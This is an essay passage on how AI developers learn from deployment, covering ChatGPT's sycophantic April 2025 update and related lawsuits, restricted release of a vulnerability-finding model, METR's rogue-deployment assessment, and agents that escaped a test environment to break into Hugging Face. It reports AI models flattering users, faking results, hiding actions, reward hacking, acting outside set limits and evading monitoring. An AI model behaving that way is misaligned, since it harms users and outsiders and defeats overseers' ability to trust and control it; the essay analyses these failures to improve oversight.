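Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He thought some of OpenAI's systems could differ greatly from earlier ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute also warned Nolan that gradual rollouts could expose the public to harmful behaviour before the developer had dealt with it. The update that OpenAI released that April met Trager's condition about as well as any release could, but it still reached the public with harmful behaviour that OpenAI had not yet dealt with.

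### The update of 24 and 25 April

OpenAI had used its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT since May 2024 and revised it every few months. The company began rolling out a new version on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of what followed.

Users noticed almost at once that the new version praised nearly everything. When someone mockingly asked about a café that would serve soggy cereal, it answered that the idea had potential. This behaviour is called *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to seek approval at the expense of truth or the user's interests. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, repeats a Bloomberg report that a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations in praise of hunger, which ChatGPT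 supplied. OpenAI admitted in its second and much longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

The fault came from *post-training*, the stage after initial training in which a developer shapes how a language model behaves. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal replies. Then the model writes its own replies, *reward signals* score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

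A hypothetical example shows why a modest change in the weights can matter. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. When user ratings make up 30% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 7.1 to 6.9. When they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to reward flattery. OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment, but the example shows how a small adjustment to a familiar model can have the abrupt effect Mowshowitz described.

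### The tests and the testers

Before the release, the update's results generally looked good in OpenAI's *offline evaluations*, which run a model on prepared questions without any users. Results also looked good in an *A/B test*, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and some of its researchers were studying related problems.

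The A/B test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people used ChatGPT. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a version that had learned to flatter was likely to do well. Testing it on ten times as many users would have given the same result with more confidence. A canary release fails in this way when nobody tracks the right metric, and a second check adds little protection if it misses the same problems as the first.

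Staff who tried the model by hand did better. OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new version before release, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them reported that the update "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously, for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI internally called the version that became the April update HH. Four employees said HH had won the A/B test partly because people were more likely to return to it every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH flattered users and tried too hard to keep them talking. Three employees said the team set up a channel on the company's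 messaging system to discuss this problem.

If those employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI suggested. OpenAI had a reason to make the warning sound vague, and employees who lost the argument may remember it as clearer than it was. Both accounts agree that OpenAI's managers then gave good numbers more weight than the testers' unease, a decision the company later described as "the wrong call."

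The decision might have been defensible if testers often felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine, and OpenAI has not published how often that happens. But the update was meant to improve the personality and intelligence of a model people already had, so they would have lost very little if OpenAI had taken another week to examine the complaint. Even someone with a high tolerance for risk should want a larger benefit in return. In effect, OpenAI put the burden of proof on the doubters, seven weeks after Brundage had warned against doing so.

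### Rollback and repair

OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the new version, and by Sunday 27 April it had decided that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update was fully available for roughly four days, though the changed system prompt partly corrected it towards the end.

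This was a quick response for a product with 500 million users. It supports the learning argument because real use exposed a fault that the measurements had missed, and the company fixed it. Willison (2025) had found OpenAI's first explanation thin but compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report software engineers write after a service fails. The second explanation described the decisions that led to the failure in enough detail for other developers to learn from them.

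The rollback reduced ChatGPT's sycophancy but did not end it for its hundreds of millions of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. Going back further would have meant losing GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

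OpenAI then changed its process. It said it would:

- test for sycophancy before releases
- treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B test looked good
- give more weight to staff who try a model by hand
- sometimes let volunteers try a version and comment on it first
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

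These are sensible repairs, and the plan to use volunteers is perhaps the most revealing. People exposed HH by describing what they saw, and they started within hours. A few thousand volunteers doing the same would very likely have noticed the fault. Some of OpenAI's staff already had, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have found the fault without giving the update to everyone. The full release added public embarrassment, which persuaded the company to act on something that some of its staff already suspected.

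The company also wrote that it had learned how many people now used ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much a year earlier. This use made the flattery much more serious than a matter of bad taste. Developers learn this kind of fact from real use because it concerns what people choose to do with a product.

### Users in distress

In March 2025, before HH, Altman and other leaders at OpenAI received strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Much as with GPT-3, the company was finding the kinds of trouble it had set out to look for. Its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so OpenAI could not see how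 common such conversations were.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The crises continued through the spring and summer, not just during the four days when the faulty update, HH, was live. Some of these people might have become ill anyway, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT caused a crisis.

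Some employees had seen the danger years earlier. In 2020, OpenAI supplied the model behind Replika, an app for creating chatbot companions, and many users became attached to theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. She later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, though unhappy people may also use ChatGPT more. OpenAI had therefore learned relevant lessons from deployment before April 2025, but had not yet turned them into tests that could stop a release.

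In October, OpenAI published its first figures on the problem in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The table combines them with Altman's figure of 800 million weekly users. The last column compares how often clinicians judged replies undesirable from GPT-4o and from the October version of GPT-5, the model that had replaced it, in deliberately difficult conversations.

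| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Change in undesirable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% fewer |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% fewer |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% fewer |

The groups overlap, and none of these numbers is a count of people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many of these people would have been in distress without it, and some may have found it helpful. OpenAI also warned that signs this rare are hard to measure. If its software wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of all users for psychosis or mania, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 560,000. The figures come from after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, so they don't cover the spring. Even so, OpenAI had now published an estimate of how common such conversations were, after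 starting the year without looking for them.

The repairs carried over to the next model, GPT-5, as they must for the learning argument to hold. It validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that in September OpenAI began sending some conversations showing acute distress to a slower reasoning model that followed safety guidelines more consistently. Stanford psychiatrists working with the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

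OpenAI needed more than one round of repairs. On its own set of hard conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as intended only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the October version. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. This is the most lasting change, because testing for these problems no longer depends on one team remembering what went wrong.

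OpenAI took two days to recognise the flattery in HH, but at least five months after the first worrying emails to produce a model that handled distress better. The flattery was conspicuous, and annoyed users posted examples of it. Someone slipping into a delusion may like the chatbot and give it a thumbs-up. Quick correction depends on users noticing a fault and disliking it, and the most vulnerable users were the least likely to do either.

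Some users found GPT-5, the safer model, cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the model was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says it wants "healthy engagement" and that people come back because ChatGPT is useful, which is no doubt often true. But HH had also won on daily return, among other measures. Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and OpenAI let customers choose a friendlier personality again.

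### The lawsuits

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide in April at age 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and instructed him in self-harm. He had begun talking to it about suicide in March, so the April update cannot be the whole explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

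Seven more suits followed on 6 November, on behalf of six adults and a minor, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to a Japanese site that records complaints against AI companies, citing the Associated Press. If they are right, OpenAI had already overruled such a warning before HH. The company called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them.

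The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among the first eight suits, concerning people aged 16 to 48. In February 2026, a California court ordered twelve cases to proceed together in San Francisco. The order is procedural and does not decide who is right. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that ChatGPT was a defective product that did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. A court that accepts this argument would apply a much older standard than anything in OpenAI's statement, and under that standard a fault is not excused because the manufacturer learned from it.

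The attorneys general of eight US states added to the lawsuits on 14 October 2026, suing OpenAI mainly for allegedly making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. The states also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing, which challenges iterative deployment as the company practised it. These remain allegations. The families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco at the start of December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

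The courts may find that ChatGPT did not cause some or all of these deaths. If it contributed to even a few, the episode is strong evidence against the unstated premise that people suffer only small harms while developers learn. OpenAI could restore an earlier model in a day and train a better one in a few months, but neither could help someone who had already died. Users had not meaningfully accepted the risk either. OpenAI had expected the April update to be subtle and did not properly announce it, so people who confided in ChatGPT every day were switched to a different model without being asked or knowing that some of its testers had doubts.

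## Spring and summer 2026: restricted access and failures before release

The lawsuits against OpenAI concern a product that was open to anyone. Some of the hardest decisions developers faced in 2026 were about models that were not for sale. They had to choose which outsiders could use these models and how much freedom to give the models inside the company.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

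On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model but did not put the model on sale. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published such a document for a model that customers could not buy.

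Defenders can repair the flaws such a model finds, and attackers can use them to break in. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If Anthropic had released it to everyone at once, criminals could have started searching for flaws on the same day as the software's maintainers. Anthropic restricted access to give the software industry time to prepare. Willison (2026) supported this precaution in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

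Anthropic gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing. TechInformed's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners used the model to search for flaws in their own code.

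Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security standards before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

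Repairs did not keep up. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and patching flaws, and its update gave a total for flaws found but none for flaws repaired. If maintainers could repair 500 flaws a week, a figure invented for illustration, 6,000 of the ten thousand found in eight weeks would remain at the end of that period, and repairing them would take another 12 weeks even if everyone stopped searching. Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months and thought they might release them without safeguards. Attackers could exploit any flaw still open by then, so the benefit of the head start depends on how many flaws people repair before it ends.

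Even so, Glasswing made better use of a delay than OpenAI had with GPT-2, when nine months passed without a reliable detector. Once users have installed a patch, no later model can exploit that flaw. Bostrom's calculations left open what people would do with extra time before a launch, and patching is one concrete answer.

The programme had two obvious weaknesses. First, Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, but only about 200 organisations had them or were about to get them. The rest depended on their suppliers having access. Second, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for general release and knew of no other developer that had. Restricting access gave time for repairs, but Anthropic did not know when it could safely give everyone access.

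### Models at work inside their developers

AI developers' staff can still use models that their companies keep off the market. AI agents, often running on unreleased models, write code and run experiments inside these companies, and a mistake can damage the systems the companies use to build and monitor AI.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, studied this risk in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard for the company to stop. It expected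 such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months.

The evidence included 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or hiding what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents show that the behaviour occurs at several companies, but estimating how common it is would also require the number of tasks the agents attempted.

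METR assessed each company over a period instead of one model when it went on sale. That seems right, since a model can do harm before anyone outside the company knows it exists. But METR acknowledged that the assessment was voluntary, that any company could have withdrawn without METR telling the public, and that companies could remove private information from the report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. The report is therefore better evidence that internal agents pose a risk than that any particular company has the risk under control.

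### OpenAI's account of a model built for long tasks

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes what happened when the company gave a limited internal group access to the model. The model sometimes acted outside the limits OpenAI had set, and in one case outsiders had used the results before OpenAI could withdraw them.

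OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. A model that works for days has more opportunities to do something unwanted than one that answers a single question. Safety checks that evaluate one action at a time can also allow every step of a plan that is unacceptable as a whole.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions and can pause the work until a person has looked at it. To test these safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and, in the following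 weeks, saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

OpenAI wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", the principle it had defended in 2025. It is a good example of learning from use, because OpenAI could see what the model was doing and stop it, and the lessons became tests that it can run on later models. But the lessons came from limited access, not public release, as did much of what OpenAI learned from GPT-2 and GPT-3.

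Several weeks without a serious failure is also modest evidence of safety. Even if staff had run the restored model 1,000 times without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be three in 1,000. A model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs safely. OpenAI did not publish the number of runs.

An engineer who spent decades checking the designs of computer chips and self-driving cars raised a more specific objection in *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (2026; V&V means verification and validation). Replaying known incidents tests only situations close to those that have already gone wrong. The engineer would instead list the features that might matter, such as where an instruction came from, whether an action can be undone, and how far into the task the model is. Testers would then generate random cases for every combination of features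 and measure the failure rate in each. Three sources of instruction, two kinds of action and three stages of a task already make 18 combinations, and a handful of past incidents would probably miss most of them.

The same engineer noticed that OpenAI's published rules for its models already covered one of the failures. The rules put the developer's explicit instructions above any found in the material for a task, and they tell a model to ask before doing something costly or irreversible. OpenAI did not mention these rules in its account. In safety engineering, explaining a failure without mentioning the requirement it broke is a warning sign, because the tests may still have the same gap. OpenAI's public tests had 47 prompts for the general rule about whose instructions come first and none for the rules on asking before an irreversible action. The real gap may be smaller, since OpenAI says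 it measures agents' behaviour with internal tests.

### The Hugging Face incident

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators connected OpenAI's models to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Earlier in July, while OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills, agents had left their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. They were trying to get credit for test problems they had not properly solved. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, also took part.

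The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | Security staff responded to an outage that agents had caused, and the hacking tests later resumed |
| 9 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
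| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

About seven weeks passed between the first observation and the investigation. The leaders who handled the 5 July outage did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to find out whether the attack had exposed OpenAI's data.

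Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests.

In September, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported that OpenAI had been slow to disclose another case involving its agents. In a letter that month, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites over several weeks. The letter also quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". If that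 is accurate, the Hugging Face incident was the most serious in a series.

OpenAI locked away the prototype and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI further isolated its test environments and began to require monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use software tools. It also set clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof that applied to the flattering ChatGPT update.

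The incident also shows a drawback of restricting dangerous abilities. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The models were Anthropic's, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face then used a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. OpenAI later gave the company special access to its models for security work. That access would have been more useful before the attack, which is a reason for developers to approve many defenders in advance.

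### Supervision and responsibility

OpenAI had good reason to relax some safeguards during the tests. If a model refuses to hack anything, testers cannot learn how well it could hack for someone who got past its refusals. But testers can monitor a model while they measure its abilities. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most agents that wrote code for its staff, but it did not do so during the hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

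OpenAI did not apply the lessons from the long-task model to these tests either. It wrote that it had intentionally left those safeguards off because the tests were meant to measure hacking ability. This counts against the learning argument, because the lessons were useful and came from another project in the same company.

Critics concluded that the company's management deserved at least as much scrutiny as its models. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling the agents "rogue", because investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour may give the company its defence. By November a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident.

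OpenAI's own account supports much of this criticism. People decided which safeguards to leave off and resumed the tests after the outage, and the company failed to act on what its staff had seen in May. But "misaligned" also describes a real technical fault. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training had rewarded them. Other developers need to know this because their training could also reward cheating, even if their managers were more careful. Training and management were both part of the cause, so an investigation needs to examine both.

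Outsiders have found it hard to judge management's role. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of how the agents behaved, using about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI provided. METR called this an excellent precedent. But according to Forlini, OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May, the response to the outage and the days in which OpenAI discovered what had happened. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony.

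OpenAI and some of its critics agree that the incident was a warning. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The incident gives some support to Wildavsky in his disagreement with Bostrom about whether small failures come before large ones. A moderate failure did come first, and it led OpenAI to pause training and, by autumn, to join calls for slower development. But OpenAI had missed signs of trouble for weeks before Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. A more capable model might leave fewer traces. The agents' written reasoning also made this case unusually easy to reconstruct, and it may not stay so readable.

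The incident also weakens the idea that pre-deployment evaluation endangers nobody, since OpenAI's testing itself harmed outsiders. None of the conditions that make trial and error reasonable on a website held for them. OpenAI took weeks to recognise the problem, which spread beyond the test environment. Agents copied some private data into a public dataset, and deleting it cannot undo the exposure. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the experiment.

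### Running a trial properly

In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers often have to write a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. AI developers have begun to write them too. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that AI researchers apply safety cases mostly to the decision to deploy a finished model. They argue that a proper safety case covers a system from the start of development until it goes out of use. They compare this with aircraft engineering, where confidence comes from careful decisions throughout the design as well as from test flights.

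The Hugging Face incident shows the problem with writing a safety case only for release. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype, so such a case would not have covered it. A case that started earlier would have had to explain why the model was safe to train and test, and what would happen if it got out of its test environment. It might also have prompted someone to ask, after the outage on 5 July, whether that explanation still held.

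Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case can also become "paper safety", a document that merely approves what a company has already decided to do. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe a similar problem with human supervision. A company may have a person review an AI system's work but give that person too little time or evidence, or no authority to stop it. They want companies to specify which failures will halt a release or trigger a rollback, and to name a person responsible for safety. Companies could also check their reviewers by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. OpenAI could similarly test its new 30-minute rule by staging a false emergency at three in the morning.

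A trial also needs a way to learn from *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident broadly enough to include them. If one unauthorised action in every 100 harms an outsider, and agents take 50 such actions in three months, the chance that nobody is harmed is about 60%. A company that counts only injuries will probably see none and may conclude that all is well, when recording every unauthorised action would have given it 50 cases to study. OpenAI's team saw a near miss of this kind in May. Somebody noticed it, but the information was not conveyed forcefully enough to make the people who could have stopped the tests do so.

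Recording incidents is only useful if someone finds out why they happened. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations into the worst ones. Those researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. A developer that resumes testing before the full investigation is finished is relying on a fix for a problem it does not yet fully understand. It should at least be able to say what it will watch for and what result would make it stop again.

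Supervision also has to be fast. Hundreds of agents were using a route into Hugging Face within hours of one agent finding it. A 30-minute limit would have been short enough to interrupt most of that activity if somebody had recognised the first alarm. Half an hour may be too long for a more capable model, and OpenAI says it eventually wants software to shut down the most dangerous activity without waiting for a person.

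## 2024 to 2026: whether fear among developers is evidence of danger

The investigator who thought the Hugging Face attack might be the last such warning was expressing a fear as well as a finding. People who build AI have voiced similar fears for years, and outsiders have to decide how strongly those fears indicate danger.

In early 2024 an OpenAI employee known online as roon called worrying about when AGI will arrive "idle anxiety, outside your control". He wrote that AGI would still happen if he, half his colleagues and Sam Altman died, so nobody else should feel in control either. He said people should instead be anxious about ordinary things, such as whether their parents hate them. The campaign group PauseAI replied that AGI is not inevitable, because it depends on highly paid engineers and an unrestricted supply of very complex hardware.

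Mowshowitz, who collected the exchange, agreed with roon about people who neither have influence nor seek it. But he rejected the claim that all anxiety about AGI is idle. He thought that if nobody controls something this important, people should try to get some control. In his view, people should keep only as much anxiety as they need to work out the most useful action and take it.

Roon then narrowed his claim. He told Connor Leahy that Leahy was obviously not powerless. Leahy had once decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2 and now ran an AI company called Conjecture. Roon also said that he had gone to OpenAI's leaders whenever a deployment worried him, and that "in each case I was wrong to worry". Mowshowitz took this to mean that the deployments had turned out fine, and thought roon had still been right to speak up. If employees raise concerns as readily as they should, most of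 what they worry about will not happen.

By the end, the two men disagreed more about how much anyone can change than about whether anxiety is useful. Anxiety can be evidence of danger even when it is useless, and whether anxious people make good decisions is a separate question. A pilot's terror during turbulence is much better evidence that the aircraft is in danger than a passenger's, even if it doesn't help the pilot fly.

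Leahy had accused roon of using calm as a defence against responsibility. He later conceded that he had attacked "the defense mechanism, not the object claim", and had not shown that roon was wrong about AI. Similarly, people who explain away fear may be right about why someone is afraid, but the danger may still be real.

### How much fear should change an estimate

Fear is evidence of danger to the extent that people would be less likely to feel it if the danger were low. *Bayes' rule* turns this into arithmetic. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger from AI is high. Suppose also that a typical developer would be afraid 80% of the time if the danger were high and 40% of the time if it were low. On learning that a developer is afraid, the observer should calculate

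chance that danger is high = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 18%

The second row of the table changes one number to describe a workplace where most people would be afraid whether or not the danger was real, perhaps because the company recruits people who already worry about AI. All the figures are invented.

| How often developers would be afraid | Estimate if a developer is afraid | Estimate if a developer is calm |
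|---|---|---|
| 80% if danger is high, 40% if it is low | 18% | 4% |
| 80% if danger is high, 70% if it is low | 11% | 7% |

Anyone who raises their estimate because developers are afraid must be willing to lower it when developers are calm. In the second row, fear raises the estimate by only one percentage point, while calm lowers it by three. Calm is more informative there because an observer would not have expected it.

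Fear among many developers is stronger evidence of danger if they formed their opinions independently. If ten developers had done so, with the odds in the first row, and all ten were afraid, the observer's estimate should rise from 10% to 99%. If all ten were reacting to the same alarming report, their fear would count as one opinion, and the estimate should rise only to 18%. If they relied on two separate sources, it should rise to about 31%. AI researchers read the same papers, and many have worked at the same few companies, so a hundred signatures on a warning may amount to a handful of independent judgements. The same applies to a hundred researchers who are calm because they all learned from the same teachers.

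### What fear and anger do to judgement

A bad mood can raise people's estimates of risks even when they have learned nothing new about those risks. For *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Johnson and Tversky had people read a short newspaper report of a tragic death and then estimate how often various misfortunes occur. The report raised their estimates for many risks, and by as much for unrelated risks as for similar ones. A cheerful story lowered the estimates by a comparable amount.

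Fear and anger have opposite effects on how people judge risk. Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, studied a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans about two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They randomly assigned people to news reports and writing tasks meant to make them more afraid or more angry. The frightened group gave higher estimates of risk than the angry group. Men gave lower estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60% to 80% of that gap. On average, people put their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year at about 20%, which would have meant more than 50 million Americans hurt.

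Emotion also affects how much risk people will accept. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) used a well-known problem in which people choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The problem states the probabilities, so different choices reflect different risk tolerance rather than different estimates. Fearful people tended to choose the certain option, and angry people tended to choose the gamble.

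Together, these studies suggest that a frightened developer may both overestimate a danger and tolerate less of it, which is the double counting that Wildavsky complained about. Enthusiasm can bias judgments of risk in the opposite direction. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, found that people who learned that a technology was more beneficial tended to judge it less risky, although they had learned nothing about its risks. A researcher who believes that AI will cure diseases may underestimate its risks in the same way.

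All this is weaker evidence that developers' fear is unreliable than it may seem. The experimenters caused the fear, so it was unrelated to the risks that people were judging. A developer who becomes afraid after watching a model evade its monitors is reacting to something relevant. Even if fear makes a few people exaggerate the risk, they may improve a group's decision when its managers habitually discount warnings.

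### The Challenger engineers

In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, wrote to a superior about his "honest and very real fear" that a fault would destroy a shuttle. Hot gas had leaked past some of the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. The worst leak had come on the coldest launch, when the joints were at 53°F (12°C). On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for *Challenger*'s launch the next day, Boisjoly and his colleagues recommended delaying until the joints were at least that warm. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

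NASA could have checked the engineers' fear against the record of earlier flights. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found heat damage to O-rings on all four earlier flights with joints below 65°F, but on only three of the twenty warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later used the data available before the launch to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was about 13% at 31°F, and would have been about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F.

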